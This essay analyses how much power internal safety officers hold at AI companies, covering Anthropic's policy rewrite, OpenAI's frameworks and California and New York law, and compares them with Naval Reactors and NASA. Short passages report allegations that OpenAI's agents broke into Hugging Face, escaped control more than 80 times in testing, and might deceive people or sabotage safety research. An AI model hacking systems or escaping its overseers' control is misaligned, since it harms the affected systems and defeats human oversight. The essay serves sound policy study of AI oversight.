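| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI's legal department runs the process | OpenAI publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days afterwards | No |

Anthropic's chief executive and RSO must propose changes jointly, which protects the RSO from a rewrite that only the chief executive wants. But a chief executive who can appoint a new RSO can make the same proposal with the new one. The LTBT's trustees can't veto a change, though they can choose most of the directors who vote on it.

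OpenAI's SAG and several executives can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. The SSC and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary receive material changes "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether either body can reject them. The SSC may have a stronger claim to that power under the California agreement, if weakening the framework counts as changing the company's safety practices.

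Google DeepMind's councils have no known right to block changes to the company's framework, and the company has already removed their names from it. The Deployment Safety Board's rules may have been harder to change, because if Microsoft and OpenAI put them in a contract, both companies would normally have had to agree to any change.

A company can also change when a power applies without changing the power itself. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July text, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. Crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory, so a higher threshold means fewer of these reviews. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. In November it determined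 that it had met the threshold, so the revision doesn't look like an attempt to avoid it.

Sometimes a company leaves a rule in place and ignores it. About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review would probably catch a Risk Report that the RSO never approved, but perhaps months later. It doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were good.

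### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, the company had to pause.

The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, a research group on AI policy, the 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

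The February rewrite, version 3.0, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing filters against chemical and biological weapons and publishing Risk Reports. The recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Anthropic promised to promote these recommendations but did not promise to follow them alone. It also began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it grades itself.

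An RSO worried about theft by a foreign government could once have cited the policy's next security standard as a condition for going ahead. The RSO can still refuse over that risk, but the chief executive can now answer that the standard is only a recommendation.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, which both involve models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

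- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

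If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither of these promises to delay applies if several companies are level and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. That may well have been the situation in late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were releasing rival models within weeks of each other. As with marginal risk arguments, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether Anthropic is in the lead.

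### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped training for a year to build better security while two rivals carried on with weaker safeguards, dangerous models would still appear. The least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

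Anthropic also argued that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Some safeguards for later models might also have been impossible for one company to build. For example, the research organisation RAND judged its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

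The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pay for expensive safeguards or to pause.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, agreed that one company pausing alone is a real problem, but they thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have credibly signaled to governments that the danger was serious. They doubted that a Risk Report that listed a high risk and gave reasons for releasing anyway would have the same effect.

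Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as by requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. That would have given the directors a decision right they now have only when an argument about rivals plays a major role. Because many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, the two worried that others would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken theirs.

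On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could easily have seemed to be "binding ourselves to the mast", but noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

Anthropic's argument is a better reason for a company not to pause than for it to weaken its safety officer. Under the old promise, the Responsible Scaling Officer could point to a missing safeguard without discussing competitors, unless the company invoked the exception. The new policy lets the chief executive answer almost any refusal by asking what rivals will do in the meantime.

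The pause that Anthropic announced at the end of November 2026 complicates both sides' case. The company had said in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it stopped general releases of new advanced models even though the old promise no longer required it to. The critics' fear therefore hasn't come true so far. But Anthropic also evidently thought a pause could be worthwhile without waiting for every rival to join, although pausing releases sets a company back less than pausing training. The old promise would matter most if the chief executive didn't want to pause.

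### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause like Anthropic's old exception that lets OpenAI lower its initially high standard if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under its new policy, Anthropic starts with a lower standard and promises to raise it if its rivals do better or fall far behind.

OpenAI's conditions limit how far its standard can fall, mainly because its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both followed this clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. But if a third company with no safety policy released a model with almost no safeguards, both could then lower theirs a long way.

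OpenAI's chief executive decides whether the conditions apply, whereas at Anthropic the board and the LTBT must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic's safety officer has fewer fixed rules to cite than before, but more people must agree before the company can use competitors' actions as a reason to go ahead.

### What the laws add

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on company safety frameworks. None of them gives an internal safety body a veto.

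| Rules | Status | What a large developer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and comply with it | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, as a way to meet duties in the EU's AI Act | Adopt a safety and security framework and keep to it | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

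The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models need more than a set amount of computing power to train. Their frameworks must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The frameworks must also describe the internal governance that puts them into practice. A company could satisfy this with an independent committee, a single officer or perhaps just its chief executive.

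SB 53 can make a company's promise to its safety body legally binding, but only while the promise is in the company's framework. If the framework includes a veto, for example, ignoring it breaks the law. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, and it doesn't have to warn anyone beforehand.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a safety officer whom the company ignored couldn't sue to enforce the framework. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small for companies of this size, and a delayed launch could easily cost more.

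SB 53 may help safety officers more through its whistleblower protections. These cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably includes Anthropic's RSO and members of OpenAI's SAG. If they have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger to the public, their company may not retaliate against them for reporting it to the attorney general or to someone with authority over them.

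Suppose an RSO warns the chief executive in writing that a launch would create such a danger, and loses the post the next day. If the RSO can show that the warning contributed to the removal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed the RSO anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues. These protections make replacing the RSO riskier for the company, but they don't let the RSO stop the launch. Part-time directors on OpenAI's SSC probably don't count as employees, so they would have to rely on the California agreement.

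New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might eventually set requirements for internal safety bodies, if its powers extend that far.

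The European code calls for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing severe risks. OpenAI has given the oversight role in Europe to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, but its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't state that this board can stop a release. Possible fines are much larger in Europe than in California, so a company has more reason to follow whatever procedure it has adopted.

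### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

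OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, although it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, based on indirect tests and expert judgement, including the SAG's. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

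The Midas Project, a watchdog group, answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the original rule wasn't ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

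OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always intended. But a company that clarifies a safety rule in the same week as a launch has an obvious interest in how the rule is read, and the clarification can have much the same effect as a rewrite. The dispute also shows that a safety body's judgement can remove an obstacle to a release. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards weren't necessary because the model had been found to lack independence, a finding the SAG supported.

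The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. There is no known ruling or fine over the release.

### Which document can California enforce?

In that dispute, both sides argued about the wording of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

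The two documents describe the SAG quite differently.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Review of models | Assigns the SAG a review of each covered model | Mentions the SAG assessing a proposed release, but sets out no procedure |
| Use of its advice | The SAG sends recommendations to the company's leadership | Its recommendations inform the written case for release "as available and appropriate" |
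| Questions it can settle | Whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and which threat models to use | None |

If OpenAI released a model without the SAG's advice, it would depart from the normal procedure in its older Preparedness Framework. The release might not breach the newer Frontier Governance Framework, because OpenAI could argue that the advice wasn't "available". California could argue that Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework is also binding because the Frontier Governance Framework refers to it, but that appendix lets the chief executive decide without the SAG.

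OpenAI had an ordinary reason to write a separate document. SB 53 and the European code define severe risks differently, and one text can't easily meet the requirements of both and also guide the company's research. A company may also be more willing to set ambitious internal rules if it doesn't risk a fine for every mistake. But a company with separate documents can keep its safety body's powers in the one that is harder to enforce.

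Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Unless the framework repeats the RSO's right to approve releases, California may not be able to fine Anthropic under SB 53 for ignoring that right.

OpenAI's legal document is in some ways more demanding than its Preparedness Framework. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and commits OpenAI to placing models in one of three risk tiers. In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI hadn't published these tiers for any major model since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and again said it was confident that it had complied.

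### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The lawsuit is separate from the GPT-5.3-Codex matter.

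The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it monitored and contained its models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

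These allegations have not been proven. But if the court accepts the argument about misleading statements, a company could face legal consequences for breaking a policy that SB 53 doesn't cover. A judge could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might affect the company more than a $1 million fine.

### Changing the rules before a launch

In the test case, the chief executive has a week before the launch. Anthropic could publish a new policy on the day it took effect, so a week might be enough to remove the RSO's approval right if everyone involved agreed. An RSO who opposed the launch would presumably refuse to propose the change, so the chief executive would first have to find a new RSO.

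OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group without rewriting anything. To weaken the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt the release, the company would have to deal with California. It could more easily change its Frontier Governance Framework. It would have 30 days to publish the change, so if it made the change the day before the launch, the public might not learn of it until four weeks after the model came out.

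Any of the companies would have time to rewrite its own policy through its ordinary process within ten weeks, whereas admirals would need an act of Congress to take reactor safety away from the Naval Reactors director.

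## Does the director's authority explain Naval Reactors' safety record, and is it a fair standard for AI companies?

The director's authority probably contributed to the safety record, but so did careful selection of personnel, forgiving reactor designs and steady funding, and their effects are hard to separate. The office is a fair guide for AI companies to what makes a refusal last, but a poor model for a safety officer who checks other people's work, because the director runs the programme.

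### The record and who keeps it

By April 2026 US ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The programme's other totals are 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), according to a local newspaper's profile of a retiring sailor, The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. In 2009 the NNSA stated that the programme had never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment.

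At the end of 2025 the Navy was operating 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and three moored training ships. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that in each year since 1971, the Navy's nuclear ships and their bases have together released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of any shore. A volume of harbour water the size of a single submarine naturally contains more radioactivity than that. In 2025 staff tested 1,306 samples of harbour sediment for cobalt-60, the main radioactive material they look for, and found none.

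All three authors work for the programme, and the director approved their report, so the programme compiles its own record. Outsiders have checked parts of it. State monitoring and surveys by the federal Environmental Protection Agency have agreed with the Navy's results, but the agency's latest surveys date from 2005. A large leak into a harbour would be hard to hide from state officials, but the public depends much more on the programme itself to report a near miss inside a submarine.

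The claim of no reactor accidents is also narrower than it might seem. It excludes the loss of two Navy nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, with everyone aboard. But the Navy's inquiry into the *Thresher* concluded that flooding in the engine room had probably triggered a protective shutdown of the reactor, which left the submarine without the power to climb.

### False records and shared answers

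During a routine examination in 2007, near the end of the submarine *Hampton*'s deployment, inspectors found that sailors had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water chemistry for about a month and falsified records to hide it. The Navy removed the captain.

A longer deception came to light in February 2014 at the Navy's nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. Instructors had been sharing the answers to a qualification exam. The Navy learned of it because a sailor who was offered the answers reported the instructors. By August the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors and had found that the cheating went back at least seven years.

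Neither case damaged a reactor. Inspections caught the misconduct on the *Hampton*, though a month late. They missed it for years in Charleston, where operators train under the director's own supervision, and the programme depended on one sailor's willingness to speak up. The director's control over who runs the reactors therefore doesn't guarantee that operators are honest.

### Did authority produce the record?

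People who have studied Naval Reactors tend to give its leadership some of the credit for its safety record. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002) called it a model programme and cited congressional auditors who had praised its "focused mission" and "strong leadership".

Authority could improve safety by changing the order in which people make decisions. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, Bowman (2003), the director at the time, told the House Science Committee that his staff first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and then looked for one that fitted the budget and schedule. If none did, he said, they asked for more time or money. Someone with authority over the programme can insist on that order, while an adviser can only recommend it.

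Other reactor programmes of the same period had worse safety records. In 1961 the US Army's SL-1, a small reactor in Idaho, killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. The same year, a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 exposed its crew to radiation that killed several of them within weeks. These cases make it unlikely that naval reactors were easy to run, or that any American military programme would have been as safe. But both programmes differed from Naval Reactors in design, training and leadership, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

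Selection and training are an obvious alternative explanation for the safety record. According to NASA, engineers who join headquarters commit to five years, after which the office offers only the best the chance to stay. Bowman said their training included an introductory course, two weeks at a working training reactor, six months of graduate-level study and three weeks in a shipyard. His section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme. An organisation with staff like these might have a good record even if its director were only an adviser.

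The reactors also tolerate faults well. If the water in a pressurised water reactor gets too hot, the nuclear reaction slows by itself. Naval Reactors adds spare components and large safety margins so a crew has time to respond to a fault. NASA's team considered this a major difference from the space shuttle, where a failure could quickly lead to disaster.

Money and customers also matter. Houston (2024) requested $2.12 billion for the Department of Energy's share of the work in fiscal year 2025, up 8.9 per cent, and the Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for the following year. When NASA studied Naval Reactors, the contractors running the programme's two laboratories received a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they couldn't earn more by finishing early. Many of the 30 to 35 critical suppliers depended on the Navy for much of their business.

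Experience must also help. By 2003 the programme had put 27 reactor designs into 210 ships, and its engineers wrote what they learned into the requirements for the next design. As a recent example of how this knowledge lasts, Houston said the programme had refuelled two submarines of a class it hadn't refuelled for nearly 15 years, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. But experience can't explain the safety record of the early years, because nobody had any yet.

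Most of these explanations overlap with the director's authority. The director chooses the officers, approves the designs and can reject a cheaper part. Eight-year terms make it easier to keep the same standards for decades. But the director doesn't control the size of the budget, and the basic physics of the reactor would be the same under any management. Hyman Rickover warned Congress in 1979 that "trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work," in a passage of testimony that Bowman quoted and endorsed.

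So the director's authority probably mattered mainly because it protected the other practices from people who wanted to save time or money. An organisation that copied the authority without the engineers, designs or budget would have little reason to expect the same record.

### What NASA saw in the Navy

NASA had started to study the Navy's methods before it lost the shuttle *Columbia*, through an exchange with the Navy that began in August 2002. The first report from the exchange, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), mainly covered SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, which it set up after the *Thresher* sank. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. NASA published its report on Naval Reactors that July, and the independent investigators of the accident published theirs in August.

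A piece of foam struck the shuttle *Columbia* during its launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers asked for images of the possible damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown whether it was. The board thought managers should instead have required proof that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and their offices got most of their money from the programme they were supposed to check.

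The two reports disagreed about how Naval Reactors was organised. NASA's team thought it was more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, because both the shuttle programme and Naval Reactors settled technical disputes within their own chain of command. The board saw Naval Reactors as an example of an organisation where the people who set technical requirements were independent of the managers who worried about cost and schedule.

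| Programme | Who settled a technical dispute | Could anyone outside the programme block the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle, before the accident | The programme manager | No, though safety and engineering directors could appeal to senior officials |
| Naval Reactors | The director, if the technical sections disagreed | No outside regulator could withhold a licence |
| Other systems on new submarines | The programme manager and a representative of the Navy's chief engineer, who had to agree | Yes, the chief engineer's side could refuse |

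Both descriptions are right, but at different levels. The officer in charge of a particular ship's reactor can't overrule the engineers, so the separation the board described is real below the director. It ends at the director, because the director is responsible for the engineering, the schedule and the cost.

The shuttle programme also gave one organisation authority over safety, cost and schedule, and the board blamed that arrangement in part for the accident. Combining the roles therefore can't be what keeps naval reactors safe. The shuttle programme had been through years of staff cuts and had handed much of its technical work to contractors, while Naval Reactors kept its expertise in-house.

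SUBSAFE may have been the better example of what the board wanted. In a Department of Energy transcript (2003), a speaker from the investigation said that the Navy's system of checks had "worked pretty well, particularly with their SUBSAFE issues". Bowman told Congress that safety at Naval Reactors was not the job of "a segregated safety department", but he declined to say what NASA should do.

### How NASA tried to copy the idea

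After the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office that year but didn't give its head direct authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for money. The Columbia board found many of the same weaknesses 17 years later.

After *Columbia*, NASA set up what it called an independent technical authority. The agency's chief engineer gave individual experts, known as warrant holders, the power to set technical requirements and approve any exceptions. One might be responsible for the shuttle's propulsion and another for an engineering discipline across the whole agency. Warrant holders didn't report to programme managers, and their funding came from a separate pool. They had equal authority with the managers on questions of human safety,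 and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

The arrangement lasted about a year in its original form. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, then moved the authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments at NASA's centres, with a chief engineer for each project. Programme managers still couldn't change the safety requirements themselves. Before a flight, the engineers had to certify that the requirements were good enough, the manager had to certify that the project had met them, and the safety office had to certify that the manager had complied.

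Griffin therefore kept the board's main idea but gave the job to the ordinary chain of command. This was easier to run because the engineers who knew the hardware also held the authority. But the authority then depended more on senior managers at each centre, who had other responsibilities.

In August 2005 an outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the organisational changes, but several of its members wrote separately that the agency's leaders still lacked rigour. John Cullen, a former Senate aide who worked on the aftermath of the *Columbia* investigation, argued in SpaceNews that "NASA is not the nuclear Navy". He thought an agency built for research and exploration couldn't reorganise itself around the discipline of running submarines, and he worried that NASA had become more insular since the accident.

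The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is encouraging, but NASA had also changed the fuel tank's foam and begun inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, so it is impossible to tell from these flights how much the new authority contributed.

### Is the comparison fair to AI companies?

The most common objection is that AI companies face competition that Naval Reactors doesn't. If one company holds back a model for three months, its customers can switch to a competitor. No rival American office can offer the Navy a less carefully built reactor and take the director's budget.

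The Navy had a rival in the Soviet Union, and during the Cold War a late submarine could have mattered more than a lost sale. But a reactor accident would have hurt the Navy's own crews and harbours, so Soviet carelessness gave it no reason to be careless. An AI company bears only a small part of the harm if a stranger uses its model to make a weapon. It also has less to gain from refusing to release the model if a competitor's model will do the same damage. The objection therefore shows why a safety officer would find it harder to refuse at an AI company, which might well mean the officer needs more power rather than less.

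Measurement is a more serious problem. Naval Reactors can detect tiny traces of cobalt-60 in mud, and its engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave if a pump fails. AI developers often can't tell whether a model has become dangerous, as Anthropic found when it tested its models' biological knowledge. An officer with a veto could therefore block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and the mistake might not be obvious for months.

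The Columbia board would answer that uncertainty is a reason to demand better evidence. The engineers who wanted images of the shuttle didn't know that it was damaged, and they needed the power to find out. This is a good argument for letting a safety body postpone a release until it has its test results, but a weaker one for an indefinite veto. Nobody can yet prove that a very capable model is safe, so a strict demand for proof could stop every release.

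AI models also change faster than naval reactors. Naval Reactors produced 27 designs in the 55 years to 2003, about one every two years, and each could draw on the last one's record at sea. Google released two flagship models to the public within a month in the autumn of 2026. An AI safety officer has little time to learn from one model before the next arrives, and some of those lessons may no longer apply.

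The comparison is least fair when it treats the director as a safety officer, because the director's nearest counterpart at an AI company is the executive who runs model development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee review work that other people direct, so they are more like the Navy's chief engineer, whose agreement other submarine programmes need.

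The board's third example was closer to an AI safety body than the two Navy programmes were. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit funded by the US government, checks rockets for the Air Force and sends a letter stating whether each is ready to launch. It has its own engineers and laboratories and no stake in the launch schedule. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with this process, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The gap is large, but the rockets and their customers may have differed in other ways.

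The director is still a relevant comparison despite these examples. A company can give even a safety officer who reviews someone else's programme a fixed term, direct access to the board, and staff inside the teams that build the models. If anything, a reviewer needs these more than the director does, because the director can order a repair.

### The danger of one person with both roles

The director's double role also has a drawback, because the people best placed to notice the director's mistakes mostly work for the director. At a hearing on how the Department of Energy supervised its nuclear sites, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board pointed to a similar conflict. The department was owner, customer and regulator at once, and these roles sometimes competed, according to the department's *Meeting Summary* (2003).

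Bowman answered that his small reactor safety section independently checked that the programme was not "normalizing" threats, or getting used to them. NASA had made this mistake with foam, which had struck earlier shuttles without destroying them. The section gives the director better information, but it can't protect the programme from a director who ignores it.

Many people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief executive, are already responsible for products and also judge their safeguards. This differs from the Navy's example of one responsible person, though a company could claim to be following it. The law requires the Naval Reactors director to have a technical background in the field, the director serves a long term, and engineers must record their dissent. The director also doesn't profit when a ship sails on time.

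### Would more vetoes make AI companies safer?

NASA's team considered giving a project manager, an independent engineer and an independent safety official a veto each. It warned that every additional veto would reduce the manager's authority and therefore accountability, and that responsibility would move up to whichever senior official all three reported to. In 2002, a task force had proposed a similar arrangement for the shuttle, in which a safety office would hold one of three "keys" to each launch. The Columbia board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent safety body should be able to stop flight preparations.

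The same disagreement appears in work on AI companies. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" by its Safety Advisory Group favours a single decision-maker. Williams and Freund of GovAI propose that Anthropic's board should approve models above a certain level of ability. This would deal with part of NASA's worry by giving the decision directly to the board, which would otherwise have to settle a dispute between the chief executive and the safety officer.

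Having a company's board make safety decisions would work only if its members understood the evidence. Naval Reactors avoids this problem because its director is a nuclear engineer by training or experience and has several hundred technical staff. A company board usually lacks both the training and the staff. It might be better to give a qualified safety officer a veto, with an appeal to the board, since board members would then have to study only the cases in which the experts and the chief executive disagreed.

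In the test case, such a rule would work much as it does for the Navy's other submarine programmes. The model would stay unreleased while the safety officer and the chief executive took their arguments to the board. The board could overrule the safety officer, but it would have to do so openly and accept responsibility for the release. The chief executive might still win, but by the tenth week the company would have had time to run the tests the safety officer wanted, and the board could ask for the results before voting.
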